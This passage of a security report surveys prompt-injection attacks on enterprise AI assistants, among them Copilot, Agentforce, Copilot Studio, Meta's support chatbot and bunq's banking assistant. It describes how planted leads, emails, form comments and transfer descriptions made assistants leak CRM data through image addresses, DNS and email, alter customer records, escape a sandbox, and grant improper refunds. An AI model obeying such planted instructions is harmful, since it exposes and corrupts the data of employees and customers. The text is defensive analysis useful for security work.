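Two other attacks on Copilot depended more heavily on conventional flaws. One was SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis described in 2026. It required an employee to click once on a link to Copilot's own search page. The link contained a search query written by the attacker, and Copilot treated the query as a request from the employee. The attacker's text therefore reached Copilot without having to rank among company documents in the search results.

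Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox and the files the employee could open, and put data from them into an image address. According to Varonis's account, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished, the browser requested the image before the software that cleans up Copilot's answers had removed it, a timing error called a race condition. The request went to Bing's image search, which then contacted the attacker's server. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* lists email, OneDrive and SharePoint among the data at risk. Microsoft rated the problem critical and fixed it on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes the attack as a research demonstration with no reported exploitation.

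Fixing either the timing error or the Bing flaw would have broken this chain, but the assistant would still have treated the attacker's query as the employee's. Later that year, ReLeak also sent data out through Bing.

Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (July 2026) describes ChatMate, which was mostly an infrastructure exploit. When a user asked Copilot about a malicious document, hidden text in the document got Copilot to run code in its sandbox. A wrongly set file permission then gave the researchers' code full control inside the sandbox. A separate flaw in a Microsoft cloud service let the code write files on the underlying machine, and the researchers eventually escaped from that machine.

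An attacker using ChatMate could then type questions into the victim's Copilot session and read the full answers. They could start with a vague question about redundancies and follow up on whatever Copilot found, whereas an attacker using EchoLeak had to specify in advance, in the email, what to take. Copilot would still return only company data that the employee had permission to access.

The escape is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2026-32193, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The sandbox ran on a cloud product that any Azure customer can rent, and the researchers found the same weaknesses in that product when Copilot wasn't involved. ChatMate therefore counts against the claim about permitted actions. The planted document gave the attacker a starting point, but the code would have stayed in the sandbox without the software flaws.

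### Exposure without an attacker

An assistant can also show employees confidential records without any attack. In a widely shared TikTok sketch, a woman asks Copilot to help with her performance goals. It finds a confidential restructuring plan and tells her that her job could end in February. The scene is fictional, but People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* explains how it could happen. Microsoft says Copilot uses only data that the user already has permission to view. In many companies, old sharing settings, public links and groups with too many members give employees access to far more than anyone intended.

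Suppose someone at the invented firm put all 8,000 salaries in a spreadsheet years ago and shared it with "everyone in the company". Few people would have found it by browsing folders. An assistant searches by meaning, so it could retrieve the file when an employee asks what people in her role usually earn. The access controls would allow this because the file is shared with the whole company.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, says there have been "many cases" of assistants revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had access. He gives no details that outsiders could use to check them. His explanation is plausible, though. Companies have long relied on the effort of searching to deter curious staff, and assistants remove most of that effort.

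Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from assistants to Whac-a-Mole. He advises companies to assume that assistants will find the data and to focus on noticing quickly when they do. His company, Zenity, sells security products for such assistants. Detection comes too late if an employee has already read about her own redundancy. Correcting the spreadsheet's sharing settings would prevent the disclosure and also stop her from opening the file directly. Bargury's argument about scale is stronger, because a large company may have millions of files and no reliable list of the sensitive ones.

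Oversharing also makes injection more damaging. With delegated access, the planted sentence in the pension leaflet could expose only one personnel file. If the salary spreadsheet is open to everyone, an attacker who compromises any employee's assistant can get all 8,000 salaries without targeting anyone in HR.

As a second control, companies can label documents and emails as confidential and set rules for what software may do with them. This control also failed in Copilot. People Matters reports that Microsoft acknowledged a fault that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite data protection policies meant to prevent it. Microsoft says it has fixed the fault. The folders were in users' own mailboxes, so the fault did not necessarily show anyone a colleague's mail. But a company might have been relying on the labels to keep redundancy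 letters and pay negotiations out of Copilot, and a successful injection could have exposed them while the fault lasted.

### Reading a record and changing it

The attacks on Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT described above all aimed to steal data. Stolen HR records can cause lasting harm, since an employee can't replace a medical history or a disciplinary record the way she can replace a password. An assistant that can edit HR records creates a different risk, because an attacker could use it to alter them. The clearest comparison is a fraud that did not involve an assistant.

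In October 2025, Microsoft described attacks on employees of US universities by a group it calls Storm-2657. The group used fake sign-in pages to capture passwords and one-time codes. It then opened the victims' profiles in Workday, a widely used HR system, and redirected their salaries to its own bank accounts. Microsoft had counted 11 compromised accounts at three universities since March. The group used these accounts to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. It also created mailbox rules that deleted Workday's warnings, so victims might not notice until their pay failed to arrive. Workday accepted the changes because they came from the employees' own accounts, not because the attackers exploited a flaw in it.

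An assistant that can edit bank details could let an attacker commit this fraud without a password or a way to get data out of the company. The attacker would send an email with a new account number and wait for the assistant to read it. If the assistant had delegated access and the employee could change her own details, the HR system would accept the update. Workday's warning would still arrive, unless the assistant could also delete email and the attacker's message included an instruction to delete the warning. If the assistant used a shared service account that could edit every record, one successful email could redirect many employees' salaries.

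As of December 2026, no publicly known attack or demonstration appears to have used planted text to make an assistant change an employee's bank details for payroll. Costello's ServiceNow demonstration is a close precedent, since it used an injection to change a business system through permitted actions. Whether the same attack would work on a payroll assistant depends on the model and the checks around its tools. Perhaps few companies so far let an assistant edit bank details without a person's approval.

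Removing the edit tool does not eliminate the risk of misdirected pay. An assistant that only answers questions could still give an HR officer the attacker's account number, and she could enter it herself. In the Enron mailbox tests, Chang and colleagues got GPT-4o to give the attacker's chosen answer in at most 16% of runs. The officer could also notice the mistake, for instance by calling the employee on a number already on file.

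If an assistant has an edit tool, the payroll system could require the employee to sign in again before it accepts a new account number. An attacker who can only plant an email couldn't complete that step. The check would be less effective against Storm-2657, which had stolen its victims' passwords and in some cases registered its own phones to receive their security codes.

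## Customer databases

An attacker who plants a message for Copilot has to guess what an employee will later ask about. An attacker targeting a CRM has much less to guess, because companies use CRMs to collect text from strangers and then have staff work through it.

### Strangers' text in the company's own records

Web-to-Lead is a standard feature of Salesforce's CRM. A company puts a form on its public website, and whatever a visitor types into it becomes a lead, the record of a possible customer. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of people who fill in these forms. They have no login at the company, and requiring one would turn many of them away. Two similar features, Web-to-Case and Email-to-Case, turn web forms and emails into support cases. Zenity Labs points out that an outsider can use them to insert records into a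 company's CRM without a login.

Staff can then have an assistant process these records, for instance one built on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for assistants. A planted email has to outrank other documents in Copilot's search, but a planted lead doesn't have to compete with other records when a salesperson asks the assistant to deal with the newest lead, because the attacker's record is the one she requested.

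A lead also shows fewer signs of its origin than an email, which has a sender's address. According to the Russian-language news report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), Salesforce stored a malicious lead as an ordinary record that could go unnoticed for a long time. Every new request about that lead gave the planted instructions another chance to work. Instructions that fail at first may succeed later, when a colleague words the request differently.

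### ForcedLeak: an expired domain

Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security companies published attacks on Agentforce that all began with a lead submitted through a public form. When an employee later asked the assistant about the lead, it followed instructions in the lead's text and looked up other records. Each step was permitted because the form accepts text from anyone and the assistant was allowed to read the records. Nothing stopped a website visitor's text from determining which records the assistant opened. The attacks differed in how the data then left the company.

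All three attacks were demonstrations by researchers at Noma Security, Capsule Security and Zenity. Although these companies sell protection for assistants, Salesforce changed its product after each report, which is good evidence that the attacks worked.

Noma reported the first attack, ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025. It has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025). Willison's *ForcedLeak* shows the planted text, a short list of mostly harmless questions, one of which asked for leads' email addresses. The assistant put the answer into the address of an image, as Copilot had in EchoLeak. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, which discovered EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of that attack aimed at Salesforce.

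Salesforce's pages loaded images only from approved domains. Salesforce Ben explains that one of these domains had expired and was for sale. Noma's researchers bought it for five dollars, according to *Prompt injection* (2025), an article from The Register. Browsers could then send customer data to Noma's server because the domain was still on Salesforce's list. This step relied on a conventional security lapse, since nobody had made sure that Salesforce still controlled every domain it trusted.

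By 8 September, Salesforce had recovered the domain and started enforcing "Trusted URLs", a control that stops Agentforce from sending output to unapproved web addresses. Neither change would have removed unusual submissions from existing leads, and Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* passes on advice to search for them. Salesforce declined to say whether anyone had used the attack, according to *Prompt injection*.

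The assistant could still follow instructions in a lead and look up other records. The new control also covered only web addresses, not email, which some assistants could send.

### PipeLeak: the assistant's own email

Capsule's attack, PipeLeak, became public in April 2026. A planted lead caused the assistant to retrieve CRM data with one of its lookup functions and email it to an outside address. Trusted URLs could not prevent this because the data left by email, not in a web address. Capsule also showed that one form submission could yield many leads' records.

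Every step of PipeLeak was a permitted action, so it is stronger evidence than ForcedLeak that permitted actions cause much of the damage. Patching a server or renewing a domain would not have helped. Salesforce did not check whether the email's recipient had any right to the records in it.

Claw Times (2026) reports that Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for actions that send email. An employee who reads the message before approving it could notice the strange recipient, but the assistant then no longer works unattended. In AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, Aaron Costello, who found the ServiceNow attack, said that involving a person was the only way to fix that problem and acknowledged that it would undercut the automation.

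### SalesBleed: domain-name lookups

After PipeLeak, Salesforce had a control on web addresses, called Trusted URLs, and an approval step for email. Zenity's attack, SalesBleed, avoided the approval step by not sending email and exploited a flaw in Trusted URLs. According to Antipov, the control mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences, so an address on the attacker's domain could pass the check. The assistant could then put data from the CRM's lead and account tables into an image address and return the image in its answer.

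*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes stolen data leaving through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Before a browser can load an image, it has to look up the name of the site that holds it. The lookup normally ends at a server chosen by the domain's owner. If the attacker owns the domain and the name contains stolen data, the attacker receives the data from the lookup even if the image never loads.

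Agentforce could tell the employee that a security policy had blocked the content even though the request carrying the data had already gone out, so she would have no reason to report a theft.

SalesBleed also included two problems involving Slack, the workplace messaging service:

- Slack automatically fetches links to build previews, so a link that the assistant posted could send data out without anyone clicking it.
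- The assistant could reply in a Slack discussion without confirmation or a clear sign of who had caused the message. An outsider could therefore use it to send phishing messages to employees from inside the company.

Zenity told Salesforce about the problems in June. Salesforce fixed the address check on 18 August, and by 21 September Zenity had confirmed that the whole chain no longer worked. Risky Slack actions now require confirmation by default. Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

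The three sets of fixes addressed an expired domain, a faulty address check, and emails and Slack messages sent without confirmation. Public forms still add records to the CRM, as intended, and the assistant still has to read them. Zenity's researchers argue that the same danger exists wherever an assistant reads records submitted by outsiders, displays links or images, and can query sensitive data. These conditions are close to Willison's three conditions for data theft.

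### Two attacks on Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building assistants, has had similar problems. In 2025, Zenity's researchers replicated a customer-service assistant that the consultancy McKinsey had built on the platform and that Microsoft had showcased on its YouTube channel. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the researchers connected their replica to a Salesforce sandbox, a testing environment, so no real customers' data was at risk.

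The assistant started work whenever an email reached its inbox, whoever had sent it. This made the attack more strictly zero-click than EchoLeak or SalesBleed, which worked only once an employee made a request. In *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, Sharbat (2025) describes how the researchers first got the assistant to reveal the names of its files and tools. A further email made it send back a file listing which employees looked after which customers. Another made it query Salesforce and reply with dozens of complete account records.

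The assistant had permission to read the file, query the CRM and send email. McKinsey's configuration did not restrict who could start the assistant, and no check compared an email's recipient with the data in it. The attackers used the preliminary questions to find out what they could ask for. Morgan's *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?* reports that Zenity identified more than 3,000 deployed assistants at risk of revealing their internal tools. That figure covers only the first stage of the attack, and many of those assistants may have had no access to a CRM.

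Microsoft rated the problem critical and fixed it in April 2025, two months after Zenity's report. The company did not explain the fix, but Sharbat found in tests that it was mainly a filter for injected instructions. He warned that attackers could get past the filter with different wording or another language.

In November 2025, Capsule reported ShareLeak, another attack on Copilot Studio, and Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026. An attacker could plant text in the public comment field of a SharePoint form, and the assistant would read it when processing the submission.

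ShareLeak is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2026-21520. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. An attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* classes the flaw as command injection, the failure to neutralise special characters or words in a command. This category fits ShareLeak only in part. The planted comment imitated a message from the system, and software can remove text that looks like one, but a planted comment in plain English may contain nothing so recognisable.

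Claw Times, a minor news site, reports that Microsoft's patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. Its summary is not enough to support that claim, particularly since STAR Labs lists an official fix.

### From one planted record to bulk theft

A single sales lead can expose thousands of customers if the assistant's query tool accepts broad requests. In SalesBleed, the researchers asked for company names and deal sizes, but they could have requested "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach" (their report, quoted in Poireault). In a typical deployment, that includes customers' accounts and contact details.

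Suppose a company has 50,000 customer accounts and an assistant that processes new leads. The assistant's login can read every account, and the host program stops it after 20 tool calls. If the login can read *N* accounts, the host program allows *k* calls, and each call returns at most *r* accounts, then the number of accounts one session can fetch is at most

*F* = min(*N*, *k* × *r*)

If the assistant's tool takes an account number and returns that account, *r* is 1 and a planted lead can expose at most 20 accounts. If an otherwise identical assistant has a tool that runs any query the model writes, *r* can be as large as *N*, so one call can return all 50,000 accounts.

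| Query tool | Most accounts one session can fetch |
|---|---|
| Returns one account, chosen by the host program | 1 |
| Returns one account, chosen by the model | 20 |
| Runs any query, up to 100 accounts per call | 2,000 |
| Runs any query, with no limit | 50,000 |

The narrow tool also requires the attacker to know or guess valid account numbers, which is easy if the company numbers its accounts consecutively and hard if the numbers are long and random. With the broad tool, the attacker can describe the records instead, for example by asking for the 100 customers with the largest contracts. A query could also return a total, such as the combined value of all 50,000 accounts.

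An attacker still has to get the data out, often through a channel that carries much less than the query returns. Sharbat estimates that the replica could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time. At that rate, stealing all 50,000 accounts would take about 500 emails. A domain name can have at most 253 characters, so if a company name and deal size take up 25 characters, each DNS lookup can carry fewer than ten accounts. However, one answer could trigger many lookups, and the planted lead remains available for later sessions. The attacker may also need only the 100 most valuable accounts. If the assistant has a tool that saves query results to a file and attaches it to an email, the rows don't have to pass through the model, and a single email could carry all of them.

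A second disadvantage of broad queries is that the model reads more text written by strangers. If an employee asks for a summary of this month's leads, the tool returns any text an attacker has planted in them along with everything else. A question about one trusted customer would not retrieve that text.

Companies have good reasons to allow such queries. A sales manager may want a list of contracts that expire next quarter, which a tool that returns one named account can't provide. An assistant that sorts new leads rarely needs that list. If one assistant does both jobs, text from the public form reaches a model that has the manager's query tool.

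The published demonstrations were much smaller than 50,000 accounts. Morgan writes that a Copilot Studio assistant leaked "entire CRM databases", but Sharbat describes dozens of records from a test environment. The Salesloft Drift thefts were far larger, but they relied on stolen tokens, not planted records. Bulk theft through a planted record is plausible given how the tools are designed, but the public evidence so far comes from small tests.

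### Records changed without anyone noticing

An AI assistant that can update a CRM could also corrupt it. Zenity's researchers demonstrated this on Salesforce's Einstein assistant at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* covers the presentation, which included attacks on several companies' products.

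The researchers planted support cases in the CRM through a public route. When a sales representative asked a routine question about his latest cases, the planted text entered the conversation. Einstein then replaced customers' email addresses with addresses on a domain the researchers controlled, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. Each new address encoded the original, so the researchers could tell where a message should have gone.

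Companies can allow Einstein to update customer records, so each change was a permitted action. Salesforce had a safeguard intended to make the model treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. Zenity Labs got around it with "prompt mines", its term for instructions in CRM fields that take effect when the user asks a related follow-up question. Nothing then verified that the representative had wanted the addresses changed. Salesforce said it had fixed the vulnerability on 11 July 2025, before the presentation.

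In this attack, the company's own staff, rather than Einstein, would have sent the data out later by emailing quotes, contracts and invoices to the addresses in the CRM. An attacker who forwarded each message to the real customer could have read the correspondence for some time without either side noticing. Controls on links and images would not have prevented this, because the company would have been sending ordinary email to addresses that its records listed as belonging to customers.

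Altered records are also harder to repair than stolen ones, because the company has to work out which values are wrong, whereas a theft leaves its own copy correct. Suppose a planted case causes the assistant to change 200 phone numbers in the invented company's CRM, and staff make 300 genuine corrections before anyone notices. Restoring last week's backup would undo the corrections along with the false numbers. If the assistant works under employees' logins, the change history may not distinguish its changes from theirs.

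There is little public evidence of this kind of harm. The Einstein demonstration is the clearest case involving customer records. Costello's attack on ServiceNow also changed records, including a user's role, but those belonged to an internal support system. Both were demonstrations, and no publicly known incident appears to involve planted text that made an assistant alter a company's customer data. Most published work has looked for leaks. In ShareLeak's official score, for example, the impact on confidentiality is high and the impact on data integrity is none.

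The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that none have happened. A company may discover that customer data was stolen when the data turns up for sale or in a ransom demand. But a wrongly changed email address looks like any other correction, so the company may not notice it until the customer asks why the invoices have stopped.

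## Refunds, account changes and payments

An attacker who plants text in a CRM has to wait for an employee to ask about it. Many companies also offer their customers a chat assistant, which an attacker can use directly as a customer. If a request fails, he can reword it and try again. He often wants something the assistant does every day for honest customers, such as refunding an order, rebooking a flight or changing the email address on an account.

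The harmful act therefore looks like ordinary customer service. At the hypothetical online shop, the payment system records an order number, an amount and the refund tool's login, whether the refund was for a broken lamp or obtained by trickery. Someone would have to read the chat, and perhaps inspect the lamp, to tell the two apart.

The chat also helps the shop decide what to fix, because it shows what went wrong. A customer who falsely claims that his lamp arrived broken has lied, but he hasn't injected anything, because the assistant followed the shop's rule allowing refunds for broken goods. If he talks the assistant into refunding an order that the rules exclude, he has used direct prompt injection. And if the shop's software never checks whose order it is refunding, he may need only another customer's order number to get a refund.

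### The Instagram takeovers of May 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, including help with password resets. The company presented the assistant as a defence against account takeovers, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*.

At the end of May, pro-Iranian hackers posted a video on the messaging service Telegram that purportedly showed how to take over accounts with the assistant's help. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the account owner's home. He requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and he used the code to reset the password.

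This was a real attack with many victims. Hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. Others targeted short usernames, which sell for high prices on grey markets. Sellers on Telegram were allegedly asking more than $1 million for two of them, according to TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw*.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give Meta's own count of 20,225 people affected. Meta dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, or roughly 450 accounts a day. The true number may be lower. Meta counted accounts that lacked two-factor authentication (2FA, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone), had a password reset through the tool, and were probably entered by an intruder. SecurityWeek points out that some of those suspected intruders may have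 been the real owners. The method may predate 17 April, though. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March.

The attackers couldn't get into accounts with 2FA. The Decoder reported that they bypassed it entirely, but Meta contradicts this, and the hackers who released the video said their method failed against such accounts. In Engadget's version, which reconciles the reports, attackers could request a reset for a protected account but couldn't then get in.

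An intruder in an unprotected account could read direct messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. Meta said it didn't know what, if anything, intruders had looked at. Owners trying to recover their accounts told 404 Media that they could not reach a person through the normal support channels.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said publicly of the May takeovers that the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts. Several reports say Meta went further and denied that anyone had breached its systems. TechRadar quotes the company as saying, "There was no breach of our systems", and that people's accounts "remain secure". That quotation is probably about a different incident. Instagram published a nearly identical post on 11 January, which Android Authority (2026) reproduces, about a fault that let an outsider trigger unwanted password-reset emails.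 TechRadar carried similar wording from a Meta spokesperson at the time.

The Decoder also paraphrases the denial and attributes it to Meta, so the company may have repeated it in May. If so, the first half was technically accurate, since no report describes an intruder in Meta's servers or databases. The second half was wrong, and within a week Meta was telling state authorities that outsiders had probably entered thousands of accounts.

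### Injection or a missing identity check

Observers disagree about what kind of attack this was. Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, called it a form of prompt injection, according to the Ukrainian report *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta* from bzh.life. The Decoder agrees, arguing that a language model cannot reliably distinguish a harmless request from a malicious instruction.

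Meta gave a different explanation in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June. The company wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate code path stopped the system from checking the email address supplied in the chat against the one on the account. When the two differed, the system sent the reset link to the address supplied in the chat instead of rejecting the request.

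The failure to compare the email address with those on the account explains more than the model's willingness to follow an attacker's instructions. Even a model that never follows an unauthorised instruction would have sent the reset link, because a locked-out owner might also ask for one and give an email address, so the attacker's request gave the model no reason to refuse. If Meta had kept the same model and added the comparison, the system would have refused to send a link to an address that wasn't on the account, however badly an attacker fooled the assistant.

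The missing check is therefore enough to explain the takeovers, though an injection may also have occurred. In the hackers' video, the attacker asked the assistant to link a new address. If Meta's standing instructions told the assistant not to do that for a stranger, his request overrode them, but Meta's letter doesn't describe those instructions.

Meta has a reason to prefer its own version, since it plans to relaunch the tool. But that version is unflattering, because comparing two email addresses is an elementary precaution. It also fits the repairs, since Meta promised to fix the address check before any relaunch. Meta also disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links already issued, and it is reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. The Decoder calls the case prompt injection, but its disagreement with Meta is mostly about the name, because it too concludes that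 the route open to the assistant lacked a fixed check, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address.

On this evidence, the Instagram case counts against the claim that permitted actions cause most of the damage. The assistant was a confused deputy, with powers over accounts that the user did not have, but a conventional software flaw let attackers use those powers to take over accounts.

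Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that assistants are as open to persuasion and trickery as human support staff. A clerk could have made the same mistake without being especially gullible if the software allowed reset links to be sent to any address, though the clerk might have become suspicious after the first few dozen requests.

A second reported method looks more like injection. According to The Decoder, the security blog The CyberSec Guru described attackers getting the assistant to enter a supposed development mode and giving it fake evidence that the account had been hacked. The blog said this worked through Facebook's recovery process and that Meta had not yet fixed it. It also reported that some attackers passed Meta's video identity check with clips generated from the victim's public photos.

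### How often a dishonest customer gets a yes

The Instagram attackers needed little persuasion because the software did not check their identity. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tests the effect of persuasion alone. The study covers ten kinds of customer service and 100 scripted messages from customers who want something they aren't entitled to. Each message uses one of five techniques, such as assigning the assistant a new role or splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts.

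Zhang sent every message to five models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also acted as judges, each scoring every reply from 0, for a refusal or a reply within policy, to 5, for full compliance. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Type of service | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Airline support | about 56% |
| Hotel front desk | about 28% |
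| Bank, car dealer, shopping hotline | about 13% to 17% |
| Housing, healthcare portal, second-hand marketplace | about 2% to 6% |

After adjusting for the type of service and the strictness of the two judges, Zhang put DeepSeek's rate at 26.5%, GPT-5's at 22.5%, Gemini's at 14.0%, GPT-4o's at 8.5% and Claude's at 6.5%, an average of about 16%. GPT-5 did clearly worse than OpenAI's older model, GPT-4o, so a company can't assume that a newer model will be harder to persuade.

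Splitting a request into parts worked best, at 26.2%, followed by adding pressure to the end of a message, at 19.3%. The lowest rate was 10.2%, for a group that Zhang defines as open attempts to override the assistant's instructions. This agrees with OpenAI's observation that blunt commands have become less effective.

These percentages measure only how often the assistants agreed to requests, because the assistants had no tools and could not issue refunds. A real assistant might agree but fail to make the tool call, or the payment system might reject the call. Zhang also scored only the first reply, so the test would miss an assistant that might refuse at first and give in after further argument.

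The ranking of services is less reliable than the table suggests. The 100 scripts cover ten services, about ten scripts each, so the airline figure may reflect a few well-chosen messages. The test assistants' instructions may also matter. The system prompts for the bank and the car dealer told the assistant to be agreeable and upbeat, and a company that asked for caution might get fewer concessions. Zhang presents the results as a guide to where companies should test first, not as a ranking of real airlines and banks.

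The scoring also has weaknesses. Both judges scored their own replies along with those of the other models. They ranked the five techniques in a similar order, but they could both be wrong, and Zhang recommends checking such scores against a sample marked by people. The Claude judge returned no usable score for some messages in disguised or encoded text. The main text describes filling these gaps by hand, but an appendix describes leaving the replies out, so the 12.3% success rate for disguised messages is less reliable than the others.

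### A trip for nothing

In December 2025, the security company Tenable tested a travel-booking assistant that had tools. Its researchers built the assistant on Microsoft's platform, with invented customers and card numbers (*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, 2025). A customer could use it to book a trip, receive a summary and change a reservation.

The researchers first asked the assistant what it could do, and it declined to tell them. When they reworded the request, it listed every action it could take. They then got it to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

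The assistant needed permission to edit bookings so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests. The same permission let it change the price of a trip, even to zero. Tenable had written restrictive instructions in the system prompt, but no software limited which fields a customer's request could alter or checked the new price against the price list.

Tenable had also tried to stop customers from seeing each other's bookings by giving the assistant a tool that fetches only one reservation at a time. When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the assistant used the tool three times and returned all three customers' card details in one message. Nothing checked that the person in the chat had made the bookings.

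Every step was a permitted action, so the test supports the claim, whereas the Instagram case counts against it. But the test is weak evidence about real travel companies, partly because Tenable sells a product for securing assistants and designed both the assistant and the attack. Tenable also kept card numbers in a simple list that the assistant could read, which a careful company would avoid. A real booking system might recalculate the price before charging the customer. The test shows that an employee with no programming experience could build an assistant like this from ordinary parts and not notice that permission to edit a date included permission to edit a price.

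### What a daily ceiling changes

Suppose the invented shop puts its assistant in a customer chat and lets it issue refunds without a person's approval. Fraudsters start 400 hostile chats a day. If 5% succeed and the average refund is $150, the shop loses

400 × 0.05 × $150 = $3,000 a day

This is only 20 refunds, but over a year they would cost almost $1.1 million. The 5% is an assumption. Zhang's results can't supply the real figure because they count replies, not refunds.

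The shop now sets a daily limit of $1,000 in its payment system for refunds issued by the assistant. If a refund would take the day's total above that limit, the system holds it for a member of staff to review. Six refunds of $150 total $900, and a seventh would exceed the limit, so the loss from refunds issued without review falls from $3,000 to $900.

In general, if there are *n* hostile chats a day, a share *p* of them succeed, the average refund is *v* and the ceiling is *B*, the daily loss is roughly

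*D* = min(*n* × *p* × *v*, *B*)

| Share of hostile chats that succeed | Daily loss without a ceiling | Daily loss with a $1,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $600 | $600 |
| 5% | $3,000 | $900 |
| 20% | $12,000 | $900 |

At a success rate of 1%, the ceiling has no effect. From about 2% upwards, it holds the loss at the same amount whatever the success rate, and fraudsters gain nothing by doubling their chats. The shop then doesn't need to know how well its model resists persuasion, which is useful because the success rate could change with the next model or the next trick.

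The limit on total refunds has to be set in the payment system rather than the system prompt, because an assistant in one chat normally has no record of what it has refunded in others.

Suppose honest customers are owed 40 refunds a day averaging $50, or $2,000 in total. The ceiling would then hold back half of that amount even on a normal day. During the attack, fraudulent and honest refunds together come to $5,000, and only a fifth of that fits under the ceiling. If the two kinds arrive evenly mixed, the fraudsters get about $600 and honest customers about $400. Staff must then examine the other 48 refunds, 16 of them fraudulent. The ceiling saves money only if staff can spot those 16, and in the meantime 32 honest customers are waiting for their refunds.

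A ceiling of $3,000 would not block refunds on an ordinary day, but the fraudsters would take about $1,800 in the same attack. The shop has to weigh fraud losses against blocked legitimate refunds, and it can do that sensibly only if it knows how much it refunds on a normal day.

Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes a hypothetical fraud that is much faster. Hidden text on a product page causes a shopper's assistant to claim a refund without proof of return, and criminals repeat this 10,000 times in an hour. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote the scenario with the help of language models. A ceiling on refunds would limit the loss. The fraud would fail if the retailer's payment system refused any refund until a warehouse had scanned the returned parcel.

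Limits work much better for refunds than for account changes, because a shop can decide how much money it is willing to risk. Even if Meta had limited its assistant to 50 password resets a day for unfamiliar addresses, each reset could still have caused someone to lose their account. Meta needed to check every such request.

### A two-cent transfer to a bank customer

In the Instagram, Zhang and Tenable cases, the attacker messaged the assistant directly. An attacker can also reach an assistant indirectly through a bank transfer, which usually carries a short description written by the sender. The recipient's bank stores this description with the transaction, and an assistant that answers questions about the account may later read it.

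In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) of the security company Blue41 demonstrated this on the assistant of bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent €0.02 to a target account and put instructions for the assistant in the payment description. When the account holder asked the assistant about recent transactions, the bank's software fetched the description along with the other transaction data, and the model followed the instructions.

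The assistant then showed the customer a phishing message disguised as the bank's request to confirm her identity again. Unlike an ordinary phishing email, which comes from a stranger and has to imitate the bank, this message appeared in the assistant inside the bank's own app and could mention her real transactions.

This was a controlled demonstration, and the assistant moved no money. The attacker would have profited only if the customer had believed the message and handed over her details. Every step before that was permitted, since anyone may send a transfer with a description and the assistant is supposed to read transactions. Nothing stopped a stranger's transfer description from influencing what the bank appeared to tell its customer.

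The bank's filters for injected instructions missed this description because it resembled normal transaction data. The paper attributes the danger to the combination of the text, the software that retrieved it and the assistant's freedom to answer.

Blue41 discussed several remedies with bunq, including giving the assistant fewer description fields, restricting the links it can show and watching for unusual answers. An assistant can add up a month's spending on groceries, for example, without reading what each sender wrote. Blue41 and bunq then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the problem. Blue41 sells security for assistants and published the test as a case study, so it has an interest in presenting the danger as serious and the fix as successful.

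Sending €0.02 to each of 10,000 customers would cost €200, but the attacker would also need their account numbers. The bank would know which account had sent the money, so this method is riskier than planting a lead through an anonymous web form, unless the attacker controls an account in someone else's name.

### Websites that ask an assistant to pay

Some assistants can spend their owner's money, for instance to buy a software licence for a task. In 2026, the security company Zscaler found live websites aimed at such assistants. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns by real attackers.

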